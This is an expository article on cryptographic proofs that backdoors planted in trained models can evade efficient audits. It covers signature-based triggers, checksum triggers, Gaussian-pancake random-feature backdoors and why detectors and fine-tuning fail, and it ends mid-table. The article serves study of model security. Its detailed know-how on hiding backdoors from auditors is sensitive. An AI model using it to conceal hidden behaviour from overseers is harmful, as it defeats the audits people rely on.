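# Cryptographic limits on detecting hidden behavior in trained models

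## What it means for a backdoor to be undetectable

A backdoor in a machine learning model is a hidden mechanism that makes the model behave differently on inputs containing a trigger and normally on all others. Security researchers long studied backdoors by trial and error. One group would publish a way to plant them and another a way to detect them, but neither result showed whether the next attempt would succeed. Cryptography makes it possible to prove limits on detection. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that whoever trains a model can in some cases plant a backdoor that no efficient audit will find, provided certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. How worrying this is depends on what counts as an efficient audit, a term with an exact definition.

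Goldwasser and colleagues use the running example of a bank that wants software to decide on loans. The bank needs a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes. Here the input is a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount, and the output is "approve" or "refuse". Such a model is mostly a long list of numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them until the outputs fit past cases. The bank hires an outside company, which they call Snoogle, to do the training.

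When the model arrives, the bank can run it on past applications that Snoogle never saw and count the mistakes. This measures average accuracy well but can easily miss rare errors. If the model goes wrong on one application in a million, a bank that checks 10,000 randomly chosen applications will miss the fault about 99 times in 100.

Snoogle can exploit this by building the model so that the right tiny change to an application, say in the last digits of the requested amount, always produces an approval. It then sells customers a "profile-cleaning" service. The change is the trigger, and the secret information Snoogle uses to work out the right change for each customer is the backdoor key. Triggered applications almost never appear among real ones, even though every real application is only a tiny change away from one. The auditor is the bank, or anyone it hires to look for such a mechanism.

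### Train, Backdoor and Activate

Goldwasser and colleagues describe backdooring with three procedures. The honest one, Train, draws labelled examples from a data distribution and returns a classifier h, which maps each input to +1 or −1. Train also takes a number n, the security parameter. As with key length in encryption, a larger n should make the secret harder to find. An "efficient" procedure runs in time at most polynomial in n and may make random choices.

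Backdoor is the dishonest training procedure. It draws on the same kind of data but returns two things, a classifier ĥ and a backdoor key bk. Activate takes an ordinary input x and the key, and returns an altered input x′ such that

‖x − x′‖ ≤ γ  and  ĥ(x′) = −ĥ(x).

The first condition requires the change to be small, by a measure of distance fixed in advance, and the second requires it to flip the decision. For models that output a number instead of a class, Activate also takes a target value and moves the output to that value.

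A backdoor may work in any way. *Lecture 16* (Choi and Wu, 2026), the notes to an MIT lecture by Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a coauthor of the 2022 paper, lists four things a dishonest trainer can alter: the data, the training algorithm, the random numbers the algorithm uses, and the finished model. Altering only the data, known as poisoning, is the best-known method, but Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that it would not meet their definition of undetectable, because existing statistical tests tend to expose it.

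The altered input x′ resembles an adversarial example, an input changed slightly so that the model gets it wrong. Ordinary models also have many adversarial examples, and anyone can search for them. The backdoor adds a key that produces one on demand for any input. Undetectability does not settle whether outsiders could do this equally well without the key.

### The guessing game

To define undetectability, imagine a game. A referee flips a coin. On heads the referee runs Train, and on tails runs Backdoor and puts the key aside. The auditor A receives the resulting model and answers 1 for "backdoored" or 0 for "honest". The auditor's advantage is

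Adv(A) = | Pr[A(ĥ) = 1] − Pr[A(h) = 1] |,

where the probabilities run over the randomness of training and of the auditor. An auditor that cries "backdoored" at 60% of backdoored models and at 50% of honest ones has an advantage of 0.1, and guesses right 55% of the time. One that cries "backdoored" at everything catches every backdoor and has an advantage of zero.

The backdoor is computationally undetectable if every efficient auditor's advantage is negligible. A quantity is negligible if, for every constant c, it drops below 1/n^c once n is large enough. For example, 2^(−n) is negligible, but 1/n^100 is not. An event with negligible probability remains unlikely even if someone tries polynomially many times (Moraitaki and Pulling, 2026, *Lecture 4*, notes to another lecture in the same course, given by Shafi Goldwasser).

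The auditor in this game knows the whole system except the secret key, as cryptographers have assumed of adversaries since the nineteenth century. The auditor may have read the paper that describes Backdoor and built a detector for that exact method. The definition covers every efficient auditor, including ones nobody has thought of yet, so it requires more than getting a backdoor past the ten best detectors on the market.

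An undetectable backdoor must leave a model about as accurate as an honest one, because an auditor can measure accuracy efficiently and could otherwise tell the two apart by counting mistakes. Finding the key must also be infeasible wherever honest models have no such key. Otherwise, an auditor could search each model for a working key and answer "honest" whenever the search failed.

The definition is always relative to Train. It compares two ways of producing models, so a backdoor can be undetectable compared with one honest procedure and obvious compared with another. If Train is strange enough, the guarantee means little. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024), for example, uses the same definition for a wide class of networks, but Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa object in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026)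 that even its honest models must contain obfuscated circuits, which are programs rewritten to hide how they work. A bank that received such a model might question why it contained them.

The definition also describes what happens as n grows, so it doesn't specify how hard it is to detect a backdoor in a particular network. Estimating that requires knowing how large n was and how fast the best attack runs, much as when choosing a key length for encryption.

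### What the auditor may look at

So far the auditor "receives the model", which could mean several things. Goldwasser and colleagues distinguish three levels of access.

At the lowest, the auditor learns only averages over the data. Each allowed question is a function q that compares the model's output on an example X with the correct label Y, and the backdoor passes if

| E[q(h(X), Y)] − E[q(ĥ(X), Y)] | ≤ ε

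for every allowed q and some small ε. If q is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the average is the error rate, and the auditor is in the position of the bank with its pile of past applications. They call this statistic access.

With black-box access the auditor can send in any input it likes and see the output. It can choose each question in the light of earlier answers, and it can try applications that no real customer would submit. It cannot look inside. With white-box access it has the full description of the model, including every weight. Choi and Wu's version of the definition adds the training data. (In much of the security literature "black-box" and "white-box" describe what an attacker can see. Here they describe what the defender can see.)

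Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* matches the upper two levels to two reasons for outsourcing. A company with no machine learning staff hands over its data, lets the contractor choose the model and tests what comes back, so it is a black-box auditor. A company that has the expertise but not the computing power specifies the architecture and training procedure, then inspects the weights afterwards.

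White-box undetectability is the stronger guarantee, because an auditor who has the weights can also run the model on any input, which is all a black-box auditor can do. A trainer could add a separate piece of code to the network that, in the words of Michael Kim, another of the 2022 researchers, "just says 'If the evil mechanism is triggered, then do something different.'" Anyone who opened the file would see this code, but an auditor restricted to queries might never try an input that triggers it. Goldwasser and colleagues use digital signatures to achieve black-box undetectability for any classifier, but they achieve white-box undetectability only for certain simple networks whose first layer consists of random numbers.

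### Auditors with unlimited computing power

All of this concerns efficient auditors. A backdoor can also be statistically undetectable, which means that the honest and the backdoored models have nearly the same probability distribution. The usual measure is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions P and Q give to any one event E:

Δ(P, Q) = max over E of | P(E) − Q(E) |.

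An auditor's answer "backdoored" is itself such an event, so no auditor has an advantage above Δ, however long it computes.

A backdoor can be computationally undetectable even when the statistical distance between the distributions of clean and backdoored models is close to 1. For example, a pseudorandom generator can stretch a random string of n bits into 2n bits that look random. It has at most 2^n possible outputs, out of 2^(2n) strings of that length. Someone with unlimited time could tell generated strings from random ones almost without error, by listing all the outputs and checking whether a given string is among them. The list is far too long for an efficient program to check, and no efficient program can reliably tell the two kinds of string apart by other means. Similarly, the weights of a model with a backdoor hidden this way contain evidence of it, but extracting that evidence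 would take too long.

Bogdanov and colleagues prove statistical undetectability for a class of deep networks. If the honest procedure yields models that tell cats from dogs with 99% accuracy, the backdoored ones reach at least 99% − ε, where ε is the statistical distance between the distributions of honest and backdoored models. The same bound applies to any other measurable property. Their ε is small but not negligible, so in this respect the guarantee is looser than the computational one. It doesn't rely on limits on computation to hide the backdoor, but those limits still make the key worth having, because without them anybody could find the key by exhaustive search.

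### Proof by reduction

No one can test every efficient auditor, so the proofs show how to turn any successful auditor into a program that breaks some piece of cryptography.

Suppose honest training begins by filling part of the model with random bits r. A dishonest trainer fills the same places with an encrypted message,

c = G(K) ⊕ m,

where m is the message, K a short secret key, G a pseudorandom generator and ⊕ addition bit by bit without carrying. Everything else in training stays the same. Now suppose some efficient auditor A can tell the two kinds of model apart with advantage 0.1. Then anyone can build a program B that attacks the cipher:

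1. B receives a string z, which is either a ciphertext or random bits.
2. B trains a model, using z where the random bits belong.
3. B gives the model to A and repeats A's answer.

A receives an honest model if z is random and a backdoored one if z is a ciphertext. So B distinguishes ciphertexts from random bits with the same advantage of 0.1, and B is efficient because training and A both are. But if a cipher of this type is sound, no efficient program can do this, so A cannot exist.

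The toy example covers only how to hide something. An encrypted message among the weights does not let anyone flip a loan decision, and the hard part of a real construction is finding something that looks random and also works as a backdoor. Still, the argument about hiding applies generally. Moraitaki and Pulling point out that any efficient application that behaves differently when given pseudorandom bits would be a test for distinguishing them from random ones, and this applies to an efficient audit as well.

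The chain can go further down. In the same lecture notes, anyone who can break the cipher c = G(K) ⊕ m can also tell the output of G from random bits, because a message masked with truly random bits gives an eavesdropper no information. G can in turn rest on something simpler. But each link weakens the guarantee, and a system that starts with security parameter n may need n^c by the end to keep the same protection, according to MIT's *Lecture 5* (2026), the slides for the following session. This doesn't affect a statement about large n, but it can matter a great deal for a model someone wants to ship.

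### What "impossible" means under an assumption

Every such chain rests on a hardness assumption, an unproved belief that some problem has no efficient solution. The weakest one in common use is that one-way functions exist. A one-way function f is easy to compute but hard to invert. Given f(x) for a random x, an efficient program has only a negligible chance of finding any input that f maps to the same value. Squaring a number modulo the product of two large secret primes is a candidate, since undoing it is as hard as factoring the product. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also settle whether P equals NP, a major open problem in computer science.

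Other assumptions are that a specific problem is hard. Many of these involve lattices, which are regular grids of points in a space of many dimensions, and assume that it is hard to find the shortest steps between grid points. The black-box backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues requires only that some one-way function exists, while their white-box backdoor for random features requires lattice problems in particular to be hard.

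A theorem that rules out detection depends on a hardness assumption. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) state in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* that no statistical defence can detect the backdoors in these constructions unless that assumption is false. The assumption deserves to be taken seriously because many people have tried and failed to break the problems involved.

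Cryptographic assumptions sometimes fail, and AI systems have begun to break them. In late November 2026, Aaronson wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that two lattice problems with extra algebraic structure, RingLWE and ModuleLWE, could no longer count as hard for quantum computers. An AI system at Anthropic had found a quantum algorithm for them whose running time grows only a little faster than a polynomial. The attack is far from practical for now. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, judged in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that against current US standards the attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already infeasible.

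The panel reported no better attack on lattices without special structure, and some new results supporting their security. The white-box backdoor for random features relies on these lattices, so its proof is about as well supported as before.

A few days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and, as the two companies note, have always existed. Similarly, if the assumption behind a backdoor proof turned out to be false, the proof would still be valid, but it would never have guaranteed that the backdoor was undetectable. Auditors would not automatically gain a working detector, because a backdoor can stay hidden for reasons other than the one in the proof. If the backdoor can be built from any one-way function,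 a trainer can also switch to a different one.

### Functions nobody can learn and signatures nobody can forge

The proofs about backdoors, and the related ones about learning, also use pseudorandom functions. A pseudorandom function belongs to a family of functions, each determined by a short secret seed and easy to compute from that seed. No efficient program can distinguish a randomly chosen member of the family from a function whose values are all chosen at random, even if the program can query the function on any inputs. Such families exist if and only if one-way functions do.

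Efficient learning also has a formal definition, called PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. The learner sees random examples labelled by an unknown function from a known class. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must produce a hypothesis that is wrong on at most a fraction ε of inputs from the same distribution, in time polynomial in the size of the problem, 1/ε, and 1/δ. Like the guarantee the bank checked, this one limits average error, and a model can meet it while containing a backdoor.

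No efficient learner can predict unseen values of a pseudorandom function much better than a coin flip. A hypothesis that did so could be used to distinguish the function from a random one, which no efficient program can do. This holds for any form of hypothesis, including neural networks and decision trees.

A digital signature scheme consists of three efficient procedures. The first generates a secret signing key and a public verification key, the second uses the secret key to sign a message, and the third lets anyone check a signature with the public key. The scheme is secure if an efficient forger has only a negligible chance of producing a new valid signature, even after collecting signatures on messages of its choice. One-way functions are enough to build such schemes. Validly signed messages form a very sparse set, and anyone can recognise them but only the holder of the secret key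 can produce them, so they are well suited to serve as a trainer's private trigger for a backdoor.

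## Proofs for auditors who can only query the model

An auditor who can only query a model learns nothing about a backdoor until a query triggers it. The trainer therefore wants a condition that almost no input meets by accident, but that any input can meet after a small change. Goldwasser and colleagues first build such a condition without cryptography, but it has weaknesses, so they then turn to digital signatures.

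### A backdoor made from a checksum

Suppose the model takes d numbers as input. The trainer divides the d positions into n groups, where n is much smaller than d, and picks a secret string v of n random bits. Each group has a parity, which is 1 if an odd number of its entries are zero or more, and 0 otherwise. The checksum holds if the parities of all n groups match the secret bits:

parity(group 1) = v₁, parity(group 2) = v₂, …, parity(group n) = vₙ.

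The backdoored network computes the original model's answer and the checksum side by side. It returns the original answer unless the checksum holds, in which case it returns the sign of one of the input numbers. The trainer chooses in advance which input number to use. A neural network can do this because single neurons can act as AND, OR and NOT gates.

For any given input, each parity matches its secret bit with probability 1/2, so the checksum holds by chance with probability 2^(−n). Someone who knows v can make it hold for any input by flipping the sign of one number in every group whose parity doesn't match. This takes at most n flips, or n + 1 including the number that sets the answer, and no number's magnitude changes.

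With n = 128 there are about 3.4 × 10^38 possible secret strings. An auditor who tests a trillion inputs has a chance of at most

10^12 / 2^128 ≈ 3 × 10^(−27)

of setting off the backdoor. Choosing the inputs cleverly doesn't help, because every answer before the first success is exactly the original model's and rules out only a single string. At a trillion tests per second, working through half of the strings would take about five billion billion years. This bound needs no hardness assumption. It holds even for an auditor with unlimited computing power, so long as the number of queries is limited.

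Someone who sees more than the model's ordinary answers may be able to use the backdoor. Anyone who reads the weights can find v there. Anyone who knows the grouping can also get v from a single triggered input, since the input's parities are v. If Snoogle's first customer knew the grouping, they could therefore set up a rival profile-cleaning service.

### Replacing the checksum with a signature

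Digital signatures solve this problem, because a model can contain everything needed to check a signature and nothing that helps to produce one. Treat the input as a string of bits in three parts, (w, y, σ). Here w is the bulk of the input, y is a single bit, and σ is a block of n bits, where n is now the length of a signature. The trainer generates a signing key sk and a verification key vk, builds vk into the model and keeps sk as the backdoor key. If h is the original model, the backdoored one is

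h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y  if σ is a valid signature of (w, y) under vk,
h̃(w, y, σ) = h(w, y, σ)  otherwise.

To activate the backdoor, the trainer sets y to encode the desired answer, signs (w, y) with sk and writes the signature into σ. This changes at most n + 1 bits. The signature must cover y as well as w, since otherwise a customer could turn a signed approval into a signed refusal by flipping one bit.

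Goldwasser and colleagues prove in Theorem 5.4 that if strongly unforgeable signature schemes exist, every training procedure has a backdoor that is black-box undetectable and non-replicable. "Strongly unforgeable" means that an efficient forger cannot even find a second signature for a message that already has one. "Non-replicable" means, roughly, that seeing triggers doesn't help anyone make new ones. The trainer can add this backdoor to a finished classifier without any training data. According to *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), poisoned data could not install it, because no efficient learner can learn the check it relies on from examples.

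Undetectability follows from the unforgeability of the signatures. The two models h and h̃ agree on every input without a valid signature, so an auditor who never submits one sees no difference. Suppose some efficient auditor has an advantage of 0.1. Then it must submit a valid signature at least 10% of the time. A forger who knows only vk can train h, add the verifier, run the auditor on the result and check each query with vk. The first query that passes is a forgery. The forger is efficient and succeeds at least 10% of the time, which contradicts unforgeability.

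This argument holds even if vk is public. No efficient procedure can find an input on which h and h̃ differ, even given the full description of h̃.

Leslie Lamport's scheme from the 1970s uses a one-way function f to sign a message of k bits. The signer picks 2k random strings, one for each possible value of each bit, and publishes f of every string. To sign, the signer reveals the k strings that correspond to the message. To sign a different message, a forger needs at least one unrevealed string, and finding one that works means inverting f. Each key can safely sign only one message. Later schemes removed this limit, and John Rompel proved in 1990 that any one-way function is enough to build such a scheme.

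### Queries that are not made of bits

An auditor limited to queries can still learn a lot about a model. In *Navigating the Deep*, Liu and colleagues (2025) recover at least eight layers of trained image classifiers by querying them, while earlier attacks barely reached three. Theorem 5.4 covers every efficient way of choosing queries, but its proof deals only with inputs made of zeros and ones, whereas most networks accept any real numbers.

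Goldwasser and colleagues suggest reading each bit from the sign of a number. This works as long as the sign is read exactly. Networks of ReLUs (units that output the larger of 0 and their input) cannot do this, because their outputs cannot jump from 0 to 1. In *Deep Neural Cryptography*, Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues (2026) show that this limitation can expose a secret key. They built the standard cipher AES out of ReLUs in the obvious way, fed it values that were not bits, and recovered the key every time.

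In slides for a talk of the same title, Shamir, Gerault and colleagues give a simpler case. A unit outputs 1 for one secret string of n bits and 0 for every other string. Finding the string takes about 2^n queries with binary inputs, but only n with real-valued inputs. The auditor starts with every entry at 0.5 and adds n to one of them. The output is positive if the secret string has a 1 in that place and zero if it has a 0. For n = 128, the auditor needs 128 queries instead of up to 3.4 × 10^38.

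A signature verifier contains no secret key that could leak in this way, but a ReLU version might accept a real-valued "signature" that the original scheme would reject. Gerault and colleagues give a repair, with a proof, that pushes every input to 0 or 1 and forces the output to zero whenever an input is too close to the middle. But Kim and Lee (2026), in *Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography*, recovered the secret key from the repaired AES in 128 queries, because the proof applies to exact real numbers and computers round them. They fixed that flaw, but whether the whole construction can be proved safe under rounding is still open.

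I doubt this helps an auditor limited to queries, though.

The trainer can round the inputs in ordinary code before checking the signature, and the theorem then applies unchanged. Rounding becomes a problem when the trainer wants the verifier built from the same units as the rest of the network.

### How much room a signature needs

The signature also has to fit into the input without standing out. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025) uses colour images of 32 × 32 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, so an image has 3,072 of them, all whole numbers from 0 to 255. A signature in the widely used Ed25519 scheme is 512 bits long. If the trainer writes each bit into the lowest bit of a different colour value, the signature takes up a sixth of the values and changes none by more than 1. About half of the bits will already match by chance, so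 about 256 values change.

Signatures that resist quantum computers are longer. A Dilithium2 signature is 2,420 bytes, or 19,360 bits, which is more than six times what the lowest bits of such an image can hold. It does fit in the lowest bits of a 224 × 224 pixel image, which has 150,528 colour values.

A loan application has much less room for a signature. A decimal digit holds about 3.3 bits, so a 512-bit signature needs 155 digits, far more than the last digits of the requested amount can provide. Snoogle would need the bank to accept a longer input, such as a scanned document. The theorem includes this condition by requiring inputs longer than n + 1 bits.

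### Seeing triggers without learning to make them

The definition of non-replicability compares two attackers who both have the full backdoored model. Only the "real" attacker can also submit inputs of its choice to Activate, polynomially many times, and get back triggered versions. Each attacker tries to output two inputs, x* and x̃*, that are within distance γ of each other but get different answers from the model. The real attacker's x̃* can't be one of the triggered inputs it received from Activate. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for every efficient real attacker, some efficient ideal attacker (one without access to Activate) succeeds just as often, up to a negligible difference.

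The definition is comparative because ordinary models have adversarial examples that anyone can find. If the definition required that nobody can produce a new pair, many models would fail it before anyone added a backdoor.

The proof constructs the ideal attacker from the real one. Given h̃, the ideal attacker generates its own keys sk′ and vk′ and replaces vk with vk′. It then runs the real attacker on the altered model and answers every trigger request using sk′. The real attacker behaves as usual because a fresh key looks like the original. When it outputs a pair, x̃* cannot contain a valid signature, since that would be a forgery. The different answers must therefore come from the underlying classifier h. Changing the keys does not affect h, so the same pair works against the original h̃.

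This last step has a small gap because the definition bars received triggers only from the second position in the pair. An attacker could request one trigger and return it in the first position, with the unchanged input in the second. Barring received triggers from both positions makes the proof work.

Snoogle's customers therefore cannot resell the service, no matter how many cleaned profiles they pool. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* adds signatures to prevent the same kind of reuse, because anyone who has seen the one hidden value that triggers its basic backdoor can reuse it.

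### Why fine-tuning may leave the backdoor in place

A client who cannot find a backdoor might still hope to wash it out by fine-tuning, which means training the delivered model further on trusted data. The usual method, gradient descent, repeatedly replaces the weights w by

w − η∇ℓ(w),

where ℓ is the loss (a measure of error), η is the step size, and the gradient ∇ℓ(w) lists how fast the loss changes with each weight. A weight whose entry is zero stays where it is. On data without valid signatures the verifier always rejects. If its last unit is a ReLU or a threshold unit, which outputs only 0 or 1, the output there is flat, so the gradient is zero for every weight inside the verifier.

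Theorem 5.7 extends this to whole networks. Goldwasser and colleagues turn any network N of threshold units into a network N′ that computes the same function and has zero gradient for every loss. N′ consists of three copies of N side by side and a final unit that takes a majority vote. If the copies output c₁, c₂ and c₃, each 0 or 1, the final unit outputs 1 when

c₁ + c₂ + c₃ ≥ 3/2.

Changing one weight in one copy can make that copy wrong, but the other two outvote it. The final unit's output also stays correct if its threshold moves anywhere between 0 and 3, or if one of its coefficients moves from 1 to any value above −1/2, because the copies agree. Every derivative is therefore zero, so exact gradient descent changes nothing. N′ is about three times as large as N and one layer deeper.

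The argument is quite artificial. A gradient measures only the effect of changing one weight at a time, but changing a weight in each of two copies can flip the vote. Adding random noise to all the weights, or deleting many of them, could therefore break N′.

The theorem also assumes that the loss depends on the weights only through the model's outputs. Many training recipes add a penalty on large weights, λ‖w‖², whose gradient is 2λw regardless of the outputs. If the penalty applies to the coefficients of the final unit but not to its threshold, the coefficients shrink with every step. Once they fall below 1/2, three votes can no longer reach the threshold of 3/2, and N′ outputs 0 for every input. This removes the backdoor but also makes the model useless.

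Threshold units also make the result less surprising. Their output is constant except where it jumps, so networks built from them have zero gradients almost everywhere, even without the three copies. A client who fine-tuned N′ would notice that the loss never changed. A trainer would do better to protect only the verifier and leave the classifier trainable. Ngo and colleagues point out that a separate verifier survives any change to the classifier's weights, but not distillation, where someone trains a new model to imitate the old one's answers.

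Backdoors in ordinary trained networks can also survive fine-tuning, but for other reasons. In *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024), fine-tuning on clean data often failed to move models out of a region of weights where the backdoor still worked. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) links survival in language-model agents to the backdoor's initial strength and to how its gradient aligns with the gradient of the harmless training. These explanations don't involve zero gradients, so Theorem 5.7 has little bearing on such cases.

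### What a reader of the weights can do

The guarantee of undetectability no longer holds once the auditor can read the model file. Goldwasser and colleagues do not hide the verifier, and an auditor who finds it also finds the verification key, vk. The auditor can then delete the verifier or use vk to flag every triggered input. But the auditor still cannot produce a triggered input without forging a signature, which the proof assumes is infeasible even for someone who knows vk.

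Finding a trigger can therefore be infeasible even when finding the mechanism is easy. A tool that tries to reconstruct triggers from the weights would fail on this model, although the mechanism is plainly visible. An auditor can show the bank what the mechanism does with the method from the non-replicability proof, by replacing vk in a copy of the model with their own key, signing an application, and showing that the altered copy approves it. This doesn't establish why the verifier is there. Ngo and colleagues propose the same kind of circuit for legitimate purposes, such as letting owners prove that a stolen model is theirs.

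The verifier need not be a conspicuous piece of code, either. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a version based on lattices, in which a signature σ of a message m is valid if

m · Aᵢ · σ = tᵢ (mod q)

for a list of matrices Aᵢ and numbers tᵢ in the verification key. Four layers can check this. The first multiplies every bit of m by every bit of σ. The second computes the difference z between the two sides of each equation and applies sin(πz/q), which is zero exactly when z is a multiple of q. The third turns values near zero into 1 and all others into 0, and the fourth tests whether every result is 1. A network that already has four layers gets no deeper. The result looks more like a trained network than a separate program would, but Goldwasser and colleagues could not prove that a reader of the weights would miss it. They left open whether a natural training procedure can have a backdoor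 that is both non-replicable and undetectable to such a reader.

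## Proofs for auditors who can read every weight

An auditor who reads the weights can find a signature verifier, because an honestly trained network doesn't contain one. To get past this auditor, a trainer has to hide the backdoor in weights that an honestly trained network also has, and make them look the same as that network's weights. Proving that they look the same requires knowing the distribution of honestly trained weights, which nobody can write down for most networks. But some learning methods fill a whole layer with random numbers from a known distribution and never train it, and Goldwasser and colleagues put their white-box backdoors in that layer.

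### A layer of random numbers

In learning over random features, the network has one hidden layer. The trainer draws its weights at random and leaves them alone. Training adjusts only the output layer, which adds up the hidden units' outputs (the features) with a weight for each. This is much easier than training both layers. Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht showed in 2007 that such networks can stand in for kernel methods, which classify an input by its similarity to past examples and are expensive on large data sets. Their version with cosines, random Fourier features, computes

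h(x) = sgn( w₁φ₁(x) + … + w_mφ_m(x) ),  where φᵢ(x) = cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)).

Here x is a list of d numbers, and ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries. Each gᵢ is a Gaussian vector, meaning that its d entries are independent draws from the standard normal distribution, and each bᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1. Training sets only the weights w₁ to w_m.

### Flipping every feature at once

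A cosine changes sign when its argument moves by half a cycle. The dishonest trainer picks a secret vector k, which is the backdoor key, and draws the first-layer vectors so that

⟨gᵢ, k⟩ = jᵢ + 1/2 + eᵢ,

where jᵢ is a whole number and eᵢ a tiny error. To activate the backdoor, the trainer adds k to the input:

φᵢ(x + k) = cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ) + 2π⟨gᵢ, k⟩)
= cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ + eᵢ) + (2jᵢ + 1)π)
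= −cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ + eᵢ))
≈ −φᵢ(x).

Every feature flips, so their weighted sum flips too, whatever the weights are. The trainer can therefore train the output layer honestly and by any method, including methods meant to make linear classifiers robust. (The formula has no constant term. If the output layer added a constant c to the sum, the decision would flip only where the sum is larger than c in size.)

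The errors eᵢ matter for inputs near the decision boundary. If no error exceeds η and the vector of output weights has length 1, the sum deviates from an exact mirror image by at most 2π√m·η. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that honest scores stay a certain distance from zero, and choose η small enough to keep the deviation within that distance.

Collins and colleagues built this backdoor with ordinary Python libraries, using 64 inputs, 1,200 features and a key with 10 nonzero entries. When they let the inner products differ from a half-integer by up to 0.1, the key flipped 87% of decisions, and the model's accuracy was 68.8%, compared with 68.4% for an honestly trained model. With a tolerance of 0.001, the key flipped more than 99% of decisions.

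### Gaussian pancakes

The tampered vectors must also be hard to distinguish from ordinary Gaussian ones. This relies on the hardness of a problem that *Continuous LWE* (Bruna, Regev and colleagues, 2020) introduced, a continuous version of Learning With Errors (LWE). LWE, the basis of many lattice-based encryption schemes, is the problem of finding a secret list of whole numbers from many linear equations about it, each slightly wrong. School algebra would solve the equations if they were exact, but nobody knows an efficient method that works with the errors.

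The continuous version (CLWE) replaces whole numbers with real ones. Each sample is a Gaussian vector y together with

z = γ⟨y, u⟩ + e (mod 1),

where u is a secret direction of length 1, γ a fixed scale and e random noise of width β. "Mod 1" means that only the fractional part counts. The task is to tell such pairs from pairs in which z is random. Now keep only the vectors whose z falls near one fixed value, and throw the z's away. The remaining vectors lie in thin parallel layers at right angles to u, about 1/γ apart and β/γ thick. In every other direction they are ordinary Gaussian vectors. Researchers call this distribution "Gaussian pancakes". Keeping the vectors with z near 1/2 gives exactly what the trainer needs, with k = γu as the key.

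Bruna and colleagues proved that an efficient program that tells pancakes from Gaussian vectors would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for finding approximately shortest vectors in any lattice, including the hardest ones. The proof requires γ to be at least 2√d and the noise not to be too small. Its main step is short. Suppose someone gives you a point t = v + r, where v is an unknown lattice point and r a short offset, and asks for r. Every lattice has a dual lattice, whose vectors y have whole-number inner products with all the original lattice points. So

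⟨y, t⟩ = ⟨y, v⟩ + ⟨y, r⟩ = ⟨y, r⟩ (mod 1).

The left side is easy to compute, so you learn the fractional part of ⟨y, r⟩ without knowing r. Adding a little noise gives you a CLWE sample whose secret is r. A program that solves CLWE therefore finds the nearest lattice point. A quantum procedure uses these points to produce shorter and shorter lattice vectors. *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE* (2022) later gave a reduction that needs no quantum computer.

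Undetectability then follows by the same kind of reduction as in the cipher example. If an output layer is trained on m vectors that are either all Gaussian or all pancakes, an auditor who can tell the resulting networks apart can also tell pancakes from Gaussian vectors. This holds even if the auditor also sees the training data and every random number in the network, because all of these are available to the procedure.

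### Why the usual detectors fail

Spectral detectors look for a direction in which the data vary more or less than they should. Here the auditor would compute the covariance of the vectors gᵢ and check its eigenvalues, which measure the spread in different directions. The pancakes differ from a Gaussian along u, but they have almost exactly the same variance because the layers are closely and evenly spaced and their sizes follow the bell curve. In Bruna and colleagues' units, the difference in variance shrinks like e^(−πγ²). For γ = 20 it is below 10^(−500), while an estimate from m vectors has a random error of about √(d/m).

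The spectral test works if γ is small, because the number of vectors it needs is exponential in γ². This limits how short the key can be. According to *Cryptographic Hardness of Score Estimation* (2024), a stronger but standard assumption about LWE allows γ to be as small as (log d)^(1+ε), for any constant ε > 0. The problem also stays hard however many samples are available, so a wider network does not meaningfully help the auditor.

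Statistical-query detectors are a broader class. They can query the average of any function over the distribution of vectors, up to some precision, but have no access to individual vectors. Bruna and colleagues proved, without a hardness assumption, that any such detector needs exponentially many queries when γ is on the order of √d, even if each answer is exponentially precise. This is because one can choose exponentially many directions, no two of them close to parallel, and pancakes stacked along any two have almost nothing in common statistically, so each query can rule out only a few directions.

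The proof doesn't cover every algorithm. If a trainer made all the inner products exact half-integers, an auditor could find the key with LLL, a standard algorithm for finding short lattice vectors. LLL finds whole-number multiples of the vectors that sum to nearly zero. The same multiples of the z's then give an exact equation about the key, with no "mod 1" left in it. Repeating this d times gives enough equations to solve for the key. With noise, the large multiples amplify the errors until the equations are useless. Noise in the inner products therefore protects the backdoor, but exponentially small noise is not enough.

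Collins and colleagues ran six statistical tests on their models and found no significant difference from honest ones. This is weak evidence that the backdoors were secure, because none of the six was a lattice attack, and statistical tests of this sort should fail to detect the backdoors even at sizes where a lattice attack succeeds. Their largest network had 128 inputs and their largest key 40 nonzero entries. As they point out, the hardness results don't cover particular sizes this small, and LLL or a stronger lattice algorithm might well break the backdoors.

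An auditor with unlimited time could still find the backdoor by trying every direction and noticing the one in which all the inner products cluster near evenly spaced values. Bruna and colleagues show that the statistical distance between the pancake and Gaussian distributions exceeds 1/2 even for a single vector.

### How large the trigger is

With pancakes across all d coordinates, the key has length 2√d, which is too long to be interesting because a random input typically lies within on the order of √d of the decision boundary of any non-trivial classifier. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore make the key sparse. They pick d^(1/c) coordinates at random, for some constant c, put pancakes on those and fill the others with ordinary Gaussian numbers. The key is zero outside the chosen coordinates, which shortens it to 2d^(1/(2c)).

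For d = 10,000, where generic adversarial examples lie at a distance of about 100, this gives:

| c | Coordinates changed | Length of the change |
|---|---|---|
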